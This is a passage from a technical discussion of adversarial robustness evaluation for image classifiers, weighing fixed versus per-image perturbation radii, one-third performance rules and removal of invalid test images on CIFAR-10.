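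The training radius has a large effect on clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), which introduces a single-step training method, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 87.9% at a radius of 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

The case for a fixed radius is that it makes claims testable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do, since otherwise no experiment can contradict it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a testable claim, 90% accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access to the network. Carlini and colleagues concede that fixed-radius balls are a poor match for real threats, but still consider them useful because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly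 fail against more realistic attacks.

This is a good argument for stating the radius of a test, but it does not require training with the same radius on every image. Ding and colleagues trained networks with a separate radius for each image, and the accuracy of those networks can still be measured at fixed radii such as 4/255 and 8/255. Reporting accuracy at several radii also makes the result depend less on any one choice.

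Performance-based rules are less suitable for comparing defences because they give each network its own radius. Under the one-third rule, the PGD-trained networks in the table above would get radii of just under 12/255 and 16/255, and each would keep a third of its clean accuracy by construction. The radius could serve as the score, but it would not show whether the labels are still correct for the attacked images.

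Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the radius at 8/255 and removing test images that the attack can make invalid. This deals with the labels directly and keeps the claim testable, but the list of invalid images comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on another network may make different images invalid, so a fair comparison would need people to check the attacked images for each network.
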